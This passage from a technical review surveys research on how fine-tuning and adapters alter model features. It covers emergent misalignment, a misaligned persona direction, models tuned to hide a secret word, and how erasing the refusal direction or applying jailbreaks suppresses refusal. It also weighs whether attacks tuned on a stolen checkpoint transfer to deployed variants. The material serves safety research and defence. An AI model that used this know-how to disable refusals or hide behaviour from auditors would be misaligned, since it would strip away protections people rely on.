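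The models were also small and the crosscoders covered only the middle layers, so Minder and colleagues make no firm claims about larger models or other layers. The most important limit here, which they also name, is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing concept that now fires on different texts.

### Using one model's dictionary on another

Researchers can test more directly whether the base model's features still work in the chat model by training an autoencoder on the base model alone and applying it, unchanged, to the chat model. If chat training had filled the activations with new directions, an autoencoder that learned only the old ones would reconstruct them poorly. They usually check this by replacing the chat model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

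In early tests in 2024, autoencoders from the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B passed this check. On Mistral, the base model's autoencoder did almost as well as one trained on the chat model. It failed on fewer than 1% of activations, unusually large ones that occur mostly at the marker that opens a text. Training it further on five million tokens of chat activations solved that problem and made it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

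The same method failed on Gemma v1 2B. That chat model's weights differ from its base model's by an unusually large amount. Transfer therefore depends on how the developer trained the chat model, and an outsider cannot assume it without comparing the weights.

Later Gemma models behaved more typically. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper released with Google's autoencoders for the Gemma 2 family, reports a test on 1,024 replies from the 9-billion-parameter chat model. Autoencoders trained on the base model raised the prediction error by almost as little as those trained on the chat model itself.

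*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also compares base and chat autoencoders on Gemma and finds that they predict about equally well. However, the chat autoencoder rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the base autoencoder. Squaring these figures gives the share of the direction each one captured, 96% and 74%. The base autoencoder therefore could not express about a quarter of the refusal direction, a gap that an average over ordinary text would not reveal.

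Transfer also depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) ran the transfer test on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model matched those trained on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest.

Dumas and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one by one with the chat model's. Halfway through, the mixed model followed instructions. When asked who had trained it, it named OpenAI and ChatGPT early in the replacement, and identified itself as Google's Gemma only after about layer 20 to 25 of 26. A comparison at a middle layer, like most of those above, would miss such changes.

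### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the near-identical activations of the two models only partly explain successful transfer. According to the paper, chat training keeps the existing features but changes when and how strongly they fire.

Galichin and colleagues first measured transfer on six model pairs, two each from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at an early, a middle and a late layer. Each base autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 100 could fire at once. They scored the autoencoders by the share of variation in the activations that they failed to explain. Switching from web text to chat transcripts, still on the base model, raised this share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, for a total of 7 to 8%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text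 rather than from chat training. The Qwen models lost very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

Next they checked whether similar activations could explain the result. They ran both models in each pair on the same ten million tokens of web text and identified the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens across the models was 13.0% at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late layers. Chat training had therefore visibly changed the activations on roughly one token in seven, even in text unrelated to chat.

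On these divergent tokens they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio compares how far the autoencoder's reconstruction lies from the chat activations with how far the base activations lie from them:

explained ratio = error of the reconstruction / distance between the two models

The old dictionary described the chat model better than the base model's own activations did, so it captured some of what changed. It scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on a measure where anything below 1 means the dictionary does better. The intersection ratio, which divides the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5 when the two models read the same text. With 100 features active in each model, a ratio of 0.1 means they shared about 18, and 0.5 means they shared about 67.

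Galichin and colleagues conclude from this that chat training reallocates existing features. The result supports them, though less firmly at the upper end of the range, where an explained ratio of 0.7 means that the old dictionary left an error 70% as large as the change it was supposed to describe. An error that large could include many directions that the base model never had. The test also covers only the tokens on which the models diverged most, so features probably overlap more on the rest.

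### The refusal case

Refusal is a good test of the idea because base models mostly lack the behaviour. Galichin and colleagues gave harmful and harmless instructions to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and described both models' activations at a middle layer with the same dictionary, trained on the base model. For each model, they listed the 64 features that fired most on the harmful instructions compared with the harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. Both models therefore distinguish harmful from harmless requests with features already in the base model's dictionary, but they mostly use different ones.

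They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction as a weighted sum of the features on each list. The approximation from the chat list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, and the one from the base list had 0.34. To test whether these approximations affected behaviour, they removed each one from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful requests, and separately added each one while it answered 100 harmless requests.

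| Direction used | Similarity to the true refusal direction | Harmful requests answered safely after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the chat model's 64 features | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Rebuilt from the base model's 64 features | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without any intervention, the chat model answered essentially all the harmful requests safely. Removing the copy of the refusal direction built from the chat list reduced safety as much as removing the true refusal direction. So features already in the base model's dictionary control refusal in the chat model, though most of them are not the ones that respond most to harmful requests in the base model.

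A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction, so the experiment does not rule out a new component in the rest. The two models also read the instructions in different formats. Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's activations at the last marker of its template, but they used a plain line break for the base model because base models have no template. Many chat-specific features fire on template markers, so some of the mismatch between the two lists may come from the format and not from harmfulness.

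### Old features, new occasions

Minder and colleagues found chat-specific features, while Galichin and colleagues found old features put to new use. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods detect different kinds of change. A crosscoder makes each feature fire identically in both models, so it can detect only changes in the feature's direction. An autoencoder borrowed from another model keeps the directions fixed and detects changes in when and how strongly features fire.

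Suppose a base model has a feature for dangerous activities that fires on news reports about explosions, and chat training makes the same feature fire on users' requests too. The borrowed autoencoder would show the old feature firing on new inputs. The crosscoder, however, must use the same activation strengths for both models. Only the chat model represents the concept on the requests, so the crosscoder might well create a separate feature for them with almost no base vector. That feature would be classed as chat-only even though its direction already existed in the base model. Dumas and colleagues say that crosscoders treat reused features this way. Minder and colleagues found 109 decoupled pairs, of which 60% fired mostly on different texts in the two models, which fits the same explanation.

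Galichin and colleagues cite research that found base models already had features for toxic personas, which harmful fine-tuning then amplified, and a direction for backtracking, the habit reasoning models have of stopping to reconsider. The evidence suggests that chat training preserves most features but changes when they fire.

For attacks, when features fire matters more than which features the models share. Refusal depends on a model recognising a request as one to decline, and that depends on which features fire on the request. A thief who held only the pretrained base model could learn most of the chat model's concepts from it, but not which requests the chat model would treat as harmful. So even if two models share nearly all their features, they may refuse different requests.

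Similar measurements on a model already trained for chat suggest that further tuning works in the same way. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy trained on 50 examples and the others on 2,000 each. At all three layers measured, the copies' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original model's. Chopra then used an autoencoder trained on the original model to break both sets of activations into features, and compared the lists of feature strengths. At the deepest of the three layers, the similarity of those lists fell to 0.71 for the refusal copy and 0.56 for the inference copy.

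Chopra interprets this as a divergence that the raw activations conceal. Part of the divergence may come from the autoencoder itself, because its features fire only above a threshold, and a tiny change in the activations can switch a feature near its threshold on or off. Even so, activations with a similarity of 0.96 can produce quite different sets of active features.

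## What narrow fine-tuning and low-rank adapters change

Chopra used full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight. Companies that tune a chat model for a single task often train a low-rank adapter instead because it is cheaper. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, needed eight high-end GPUs to fully fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights, but only one to train an adapter for it.

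### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

A layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. An adapter leaves *W* frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

output = (*W* + *sBA*)*x*

If *W* is an *m* × *n* matrix, then *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*, where *r* is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor *s* is fixed, and training changes only *B* and *A*. Since *B* starts at zero, the adapted model begins as an exact copy of its source checkpoint.

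A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072 (4,096 × 16 in *B* and 16 × 4,096 in *A*), or 0.78% as many. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192, about 0.05% as many.

At rank one, *B* is a single column *u* and *A* a single row *v*, so the adapter adds *s*(*v* · *x*)*u* to the output. The dot product measures how far the input *x* points along *v*, and the adapter adds a proportional amount of *u*. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs, so for any text it can change that matrix's output only within a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional output space.

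The rank limits the number of directions an adapter can write along, but not the size of the change. Training can make *u* and *v* large, and researchers sometimes set *s* as high as 256 for a rank-one adapter. The direction also matters. Arditi and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests by adding a single direction to their activations, and an adapter that wrote along that direction could have a similar effect. Most adapters also alter many layers, and each altered output feeds into the next layer.

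*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) measured this build-up. The study trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the pretrained Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 general instructions, and recorded how far each one moved the activations. At rank 4 the average change had a length of 18 at layer 5 and 321 at layer 38. Rank made little difference, and at rank 32 the length at layer 38 was 331. Activations tend to grow with depth anyway, so amplification probably accounts for only part of the increase.

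Prasanth K also argues that adapters write in directions that the base model's features do not cover. Google's autoencoders for the base model reconstructed the change in activations so badly that predicting no change would have been more accurate. New autoencoders trained on the changes themselves cut the error by 46% to 86%. This is weak evidence, because Google trained its autoencoders on whole activations, not on differences between them. The new dictionaries' directions also had a median similarity of about 0.066 to their nearest neighbours in Google's dictionary, roughly what random directions would have in a space that large, but many of the new entries may never have moved far from their random starting values.

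### What a rank-one adapter can do

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested how much of a large improvement fits into the smallest possible adapter. They trained two copies of the chat model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They fully fine-tuned one copy and gave the other a rank-one adapter on the main matrices of every layer. The adapter's size was less than 0.03% of the model's weights.

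| Benchmark | Source model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the 73% depends on a handful of questions, but the pattern is the same on all three benchmarks. The adapter probably made the model use abilities it already had, at greater length and with more checking, since a thousand examples and 0.03% of the weights are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. The adapter's components were active on mathematical symbols and on words such as "Wait", which often mark backtracking. Ward and colleagues added the components' directions to the activations to test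 whether they cause the behaviour, but the results were inconclusive.

Small adapters can also spread bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a plain loss of refusals and cites earlier research that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter.

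Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated that experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. The broad misalignment appeared again, but details of the earlier account did not hold up. Earlier researchers had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, but this turn appeared only in the first round of training. The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, but much of that effect disappeared when they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. The adapter made the model answer innocent questions badly, but it did not make the model much more willing to help with a standard set of harmful requests.

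Drake and Eberstadt found that a lower-rank adapter can cause more broad misalignment than a higher-rank one. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, collecting 800 answers at each rank. The share of broadly misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced about 0.3%.

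Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the pretrained model already has a direction for a misaligned persona. A low-rank adapter can most easily fit the training data by strengthening that direction, since such a character might write insecure code. Training with more capacity can learn the coding habit separately. Consistent with this, the average change in activations had a cosine similarity of +0.17 with the persona direction at rank 1 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. They also copied the direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, and 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. So models that diverge before chat training can still share such a direction, although the effect of copying it was small.

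The pattern does not generalise far. On the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned. All the models came from one family.

In a side result more relevant to ordinary task tuning, Drake and Eberstadt found that when they trained the chat model on code, most of the change in its activations pointed back towards the pretrained base model (cosine similarity 0.75 to 0.80). This held for secure and insecure code, and for adapters and full fine-tuning. Even harmless coding data had therefore undone some of what chat training added. Part of this may come from their plain-text training format, which lacks chat markers.

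In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that narrow tuning works through what the model has already learned. They needed only a model's activations from before narrow tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The shifts on training questions also overlapped moderately or strongly with those on unrelated test questions.

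### New dominant directions in the weights

Researchers can also compare the weights themselves. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks any matrix into a ranked list of directions, each with a strength. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, checked whether the strongest directions of a tuned matrix resemble those of the original. They call a tuned direction *y* an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original directions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

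max cos(*y*, *x*ᵢ) < ε

The experiments varied ε, the similarity threshold. They covered Llama 2 7B tuned on code or mathematics, and the smaller model RoBERTa tuned on six classification tasks. Adapters produced intruders among the ten strongest directions of many matrices. For Llama, this happened at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders, because it slightly adjusted the existing directions instead. A Llama adapter of rank 2,048 behaved like full fine-tuning.

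Intruders interfere with what the model learned before fine-tuning and contribute little to the new task. In one Llama model tuned on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%, while the damage tuning had done to general language ability shrank by a third. When they tuned RoBERTa with low-rank adapters on several tasks in a row, each task added intruders, and the model forgot earlier tasks faster than under full fine-tuning.

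After tuning on a single task, though, the adapter models usually forgot less than the fully tuned ones. Similarity in weight structure is therefore a poor guide to similarity in behaviour. A fully tuned variant can keep nearly all the original weight directions and still behave less like its source than an adapter variant with obvious intruder dimensions.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders appear. From the original weights alone they calculate a threshold for each layer, θ, and divide it by the strength of the adapter's strongest direction, σ:

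critical scale = θ / σ

If the critical scale is below 1, the adapter at its trained strength has created an intruder in that layer. Over 18 adapters on seven models, the calculated critical scale was within a factor of two of the true value in 82% of the layers tested. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none reaches the threshold.

With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in none of OLMo 2's layers, 8% to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and 91% of Mistral's. The Mistral adapter was so far past its threshold that doubling its strength ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A rank-16 OLMo 2 adapter did little harm even at four times its trained strength. How much an adapter disturbs the source checkpoint therefore depends heavily on that checkpoint, and neither a developer nor a thief can predict it from the adapter's rank alone.

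The weight change from fine-tuning usually reflects the task. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this for monitoring, comparing a tuned model's activations with the main directions of its weight change to estimate when newly trained behaviour is active. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the original weight directions stayed stable under every tuning method tested. When CLIP was fine-tuned on photographs of flowers, the strongest directions of the weight change represented concepts such as alpine flowers.

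### A trace that shows on unrelated text

The most detailed evidence on narrow tuning comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025), which examined 33 narrowly tuned models based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned to play a guessing game while hiding a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

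Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, does not need the tuning data:

1. The source model and the tuned model both read the opening of 10,000 random web texts.
2. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers subtract the source model's middle-layer activations from the tuned model's and average the result over all the texts.
3. They insert the average difference into a short prompt that leads the model to output related words, or add it to the tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions.

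Averaging cancels changes that vary from text to text and keeps those common to all of them. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words concerned the subject of the tuning, even though the web texts did not, so the tuning also affected unrelated texts. Adding the difference to the activations of the model trained on risky investing made it answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

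The trace's usefulness was measured by giving it to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model was trained on. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A second model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it identified the broad subject and 4 or more meant it identified specific details.

| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
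|---|---|---|
| With the activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without them, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well in a harder comparison. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the pretrained base model instead of those of the chat model, so the difference also included all of chat training. A few rounds of narrow tuning had left a stronger constant trace than all of chat training.

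The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they ran three tuned models while resetting the activations along the difference to the source model's values. All three became worse at predicting their tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if they had overfitted. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, resetting any direction did some harm, so the test was inconclusive for that model.

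To weaken the trace, the researchers mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into the 40,000 tuning documents. Adding one web text for every ten tuning documents reduced the trace considerably. When the two were mixed in equal numbers, the agents no longer averaged above grade 2 for any model. The added text also made models learn the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, which lost the trace at the smallest amount of web text.

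Models tuned on broad chat data showed little or no trace, and image-and-text models adapted to a specialist field fell in between. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly tuned models, which safety researchers often use as stand-ins, may be unrealistic substitutes for chat-tuned models. A deployed variant resembles the 33 models if the company tuned it only on its own support transcripts, but not if it mixed in general conversations.

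Mixing ordinary texts into the tuning data hides the trace more than it removes it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' scores for every possible next token and counts which tokens the tuned model most often favours. This recovered more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary texts for each tuning document. The method needs only the models' output scores, but for the whole vocabulary, which commercial services seldom reveal.

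The shift in activations is present before the model has read any request. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns activations into a written description and rebuilds them from it. They applied it to the difference in activations between models fine-tuned to hide a secret word and their source models, and for most of the models the description included the word. The most informative positions came before the user's message. The tool was trained only on the source models, but it rebuilt the lightly tuned models' activations nearly as well as the source models', with a noticeable loss only for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. Most of what the tool could describe in a source model was therefore still present in its fine-tuned variant.

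### Why crosscoders overlook narrow changes

Standard crosscoders usually miss such a shift, although they should be a natural tool for finding it. They are biased towards shared features, which also hides some of what chat training adds. A shift one-twentieth as long as a typical activation has only 0.25% of the activation's squared length, so ignoring it adds very little to a crosscoder's reconstruction error.

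*Delta-Crosscoder* changes what the training rewards. Its additional loss term asks the crosscoder to predict the difference between the models' activations directly:

tuned activations − source activations ≈ *f*₁(*c*₁ − *b*₁) + *f*₂(*c*₂ − *b*₂) + …

As before, each *f* is a feature strength, with *b* for the source model and *c* for the tuned one. The small shift is now the whole target instead of a negligible part of a larger one. The method also reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and excludes them from this sum, so the remaining features have to account for the difference.

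The third change is in the training texts. Each model writes replies to half of 200,000 general prompts, and both models then read every prompt with its reply. The tuned model's replies tend to drift towards its training, so these texts reveal differences that would be only faint in web text.

The method's developers tested it on ten models of the same four kinds used in the Activation Difference Lens study. They took the three features most specific to each tuned model and added or subtracted them while the model answered unrelated prompts. In every case they found features that produced or suppressed the trained behaviour, whereas earlier crosscoders had found none with a comparable effect. The method performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, without an agent to interpret the result. The features included one for cats combined with numbers and, in a model trained on harmful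 advice, one for the apologies and statements of inability typical of refusals. The developers included the tuning data by default when training the crosscoder, but they report similar results without it.

### What task tuning does to a deployed variant

For a variant tuned lightly on one task, the evidence fits a simple approximation in which the model keeps most of its features and adds much the same shift δ to its activations on every text:

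variant activations ≈ source activations + δ

Such a shift would leave the refusal direction where it was. That direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and δ appears in both averages:

(harmful + δ) − (harmless + δ) = harmful − harmless

The shift could still affect how often the variant refuses. If δ points partly against the refusal direction, it slightly lowers every request's activation along that direction, and the variant may answer some requests that the source would decline. If δ points partly along the refusal direction, the variant refuses more, and an attack that barely worked on the stolen copy may fail.

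The approximation has limits. In Chopra's fully tuned models, the change also varied from text to text around its average. A single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of that variation at an early layer, but the largest direction at a late layer accounted for only 17% to 33%. Later layers seem to turn a simple shift into something more complicated. The approximation may not hold at all for more heavily specialised models. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compared a published medical model with the general model it was built from and found a broad change, spread over many layers and many directions. A thief would have a less faithful copy of a model with that much training than of one with a small customer-service adapter.

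## Whether the refusal mechanism stays in place

A constant shift in a variant's activations would leave the refusal direction unchanged. Real fine-tuning does more than that, and researchers who measure the direction before and after fine-tuning usually find that it has moved. A thief who has studied refusal in the stolen copy needs to know how far it moved, but no single number is enough, because a variant can keep the direction and still refuse less often, or it can go on refusing through another mechanism.

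### How researchers measure the direction

Arditi and colleagues calculate the refusal direction from a chat model's activations on two sets of 128 instructions, one harmful and one harmless. Take one layer and one position at the end of the prompt, and write *x*(*t*) for the activations there when the model reads instruction *t*. The direction is the average over the harmful set *H* minus the average over the harmless set *B*:

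*r* = (1/|*H*|) Σ *x*(*t*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ *x*(*t*)

The first sum runs over *H* and the second over *B*. Suppose the activations had only two entries, with averages of (5, 2) for the harmful instructions and (1, 2) for the harmless ones. Then *r* = (4, 0). To score a new request, researchers scale *r* to length 1 and take its dot product with the request's activations. A request with activations (4.5, 7) would score 4.5, close to the harmful average of 5. The 7 would not affect the score because the second entry of *r* is 0.

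Averaging removes the effects of topic and wording only if they vary in the same way in both sets. If most of the harmful instructions concerned weapons and most of the harmless ones concerned cooking, *r* would partly point from cooking to weapons. Arditi and colleagues therefore calculated a candidate direction for every layer and several positions, and kept the one that most affected refusal in tests on other instructions while least disturbing the model's other behaviour. Intervening on that one direction could switch refusal off or on in all 13 chat models.

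Jailbreaks also seem to act on this direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured how strongly harmful requests activated it with and without six jailbreak methods. All six weakened the activation, by up to 83%. Attacks that look very different may therefore succeed in much the same way, so what happens to this direction in a variant is important for attack transfer.

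Refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that the directions for its 11 categories of refusal typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Erasing the safety direction mostly stopped refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as vague questions or tasks beyond their abilities. The paper also cites Zhang and Sun (2026), who separate a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. But the other directions do not make up for the loss of one. When Coalson and Hong erased a single direction from four chat models, harmful requests succeeded far more often in all of them.

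The question of whether refusal survives fine-tuning therefore has three parts:

1. Presence: does the variant still separate harmful from harmless requests along nearly the same direction?
2. Response: do harmful requests still score as high along that direction?
3. Control: does changing the activations along that direction still change whether the model refuses?

### From pretrained model to chat model

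Arditi and colleagues assumed that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) by giving three base models 100 harmful requests and counting the replies that opened with stock refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The base models' rates depend heavily on the prompt's format, so the exact figure matters less than the finding that they often refuse.

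They then applied each chat model's refusal direction to its base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, it controlled refusal in the base model too. Adding it made the base models refuse most harmful requests, and erasing it nearly eliminated their refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. The chat model's direction could make the base model refuse more, but erasing that direction did not stop the base model's own refusals. Erasing the base model's direction did not stop the chat model's refusals either. The base model refused with short, blunt statements, while the chat model gave long moral explanations.

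LLaMA 1's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, whereas the newer models may have learned chatbot-style refusal from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. Kissane and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, because LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model. One reader of the post suspected that the supposed base models had received undisclosed safety training. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data are public, refused 13% of harmful requests. Some refusal therefore arises from pretraining alone, though less than one would infer from the 48% average.

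Du and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained models and reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that post-training changes the refusal direction. They transferred the direction the other way, from the base model into the chat model. The table gives the share of requests that each chat model refused, with the direction erased for harmful requests and added for harmless ones.

| Chat model | Harmful, unmodified | Harmful, own direction erased | Harmful, base direction erased | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
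|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the chat model. The truth direction transferred much better. A simple classifier trained on the activations of the base Llama 3.1 told true statements from false ones in the chat model about as accurately as one trained on the chat model itself. Their accuracy differed by less than four percentage points on each of six sets of statements.

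The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. In Gemma, the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction fails in the chat model. Both results can hold if chat training kept the base model's refusal mechanism and added to it. The chat direction would then include what the base model uses, but the base direction would lack what chat training added.

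Some of the failed transfer may also come from the direction being poorly measured in base models. In the Llama 3.1 base model, erasing the model's own direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, although adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Because the model refuses only about a fifth of harmful requests, the average used to find the direction comes mostly from requests it was willing to answer, so the direction may reflect the subject matter of the requests more than refusal. Du and colleagues also describe the transfer in Qwen as unsuccessful, although erasing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%. The base direction did much worse only when they added it to harmless requests.

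Du and colleagues also compared Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 with a sibling that learned to refuse separately, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the same base model on a different set of instructions. Erasing the sibling's refusal direction from Meta's chat model cut refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the chat model refuse 98% of harmless requests. A thief who stole one of these models would learn a good deal about how the other refuses, and considerably more than they could learn from the shared base model.

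### From chat model to variant

For most thefts, the important step is the one from a chat model to a variant tuned for some task. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined five such published variants in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. Three were tuned from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, on medicine, law and finance, and two from Gemma 2 9B, on medicine and finance.

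The refusal direction was calculated separately in each source and each variant, and the most effective place to read it differed from the source in all five variants. In the medical Llama model, that place moved from layer 14 to layer 13 and from the last position of the prompt to four positions earlier. In the medical Gemma model, it moved from layer 31 to layer 21 but stayed at the last position.

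Next they tested whether the source's direction still worked inside the medical Llama variant. They changed one layer's weights to slightly strengthen its output along a chosen direction, then ran an automated attack against the modified model. The attack succeeded 31% of the time against the unmodified variant. Strengthening the variant's own direction reduced this to 25%, while strengthening the source's direction in the same layer reduced it to 4%. Strengthening the source's direction in the layer where the source model had carried it reduced the success rate only to 20%.

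The old direction can therefore still cause refusal in the variant, and it did so better than the newly measured one, but it works best at the layer refusal has moved to. The researchers ran the attack afresh on each modified model, so the fall from 31% to 4% measures how hard the variant is to attack directly, not whether attacks transfer. They also strengthened the old direction but did not test erasing it, so the experiment does not show that the variant's everyday refusals depend on it.

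To find out why the old direction worked better, Chhabra and colleagues gave the source and the variant 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests and measured how well the scores separated the two groups:

*d*′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / typical spread within a group

Fine-tuning reduced this separation along the source's direction, the variant's own direction and a new one calculated from half of the requests. The layer also wrote about a quarter less along each direction when it processed harmful requests. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own weights. The part of the model that carries refusal was largely intact, but it received a weaker signal from earlier layers. The source's direction had the advantage because strengthening it mainly affected harmful requests, and did so at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the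 first word of its reply.

The source's direction was still present in this variant and could still control refusal, but harmful requests activated it less, which would help an attacker. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 4, and a plain harmful request scores 8 in the source checkpoint. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 5 works on the source, because 8 − 5 = 3. If fine-tuning weakens the signal by a quarter, the same request scores 6 in the variant, and the jailbreak lowers it to 1. A weaker jailbreak that lowers the score by 3 fails on the source, where the result is 5, but works on the variant, where it is 3. The thief might have discarded this weaker jailbreak after testing it on the stolen copy. The example assumes that the threshold stays the same and that a jailbreak lowers the score equally in both models. The second assumption may fail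 for attacks that fit the source's exact weights.

Chhabra and colleagues used their finding to develop a repair called SPECTRA, which strengthens the source's direction only in the part of the layer that is most active on harmful requests. In the two Gemma variants, the success rate of the automated attack fell from 36% to 0% and from 66% to 1%. It fell less in the Llama variants, from 31% to 6% for medicine, from 66% to 43% for law and from 62% to 47% for finance. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The method needs no further training, but the researchers had to choose the strength separately for each variant. A thief who has the source checkpoint can also calculate the direction that the repair uses.

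### Drift during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction during training to see when it moves, which a comparison of finished models doesn't show. They trained low-rank adapters for three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) on 6,659 worked examples of reasoning and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. At successive checkpoints they recalculated the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

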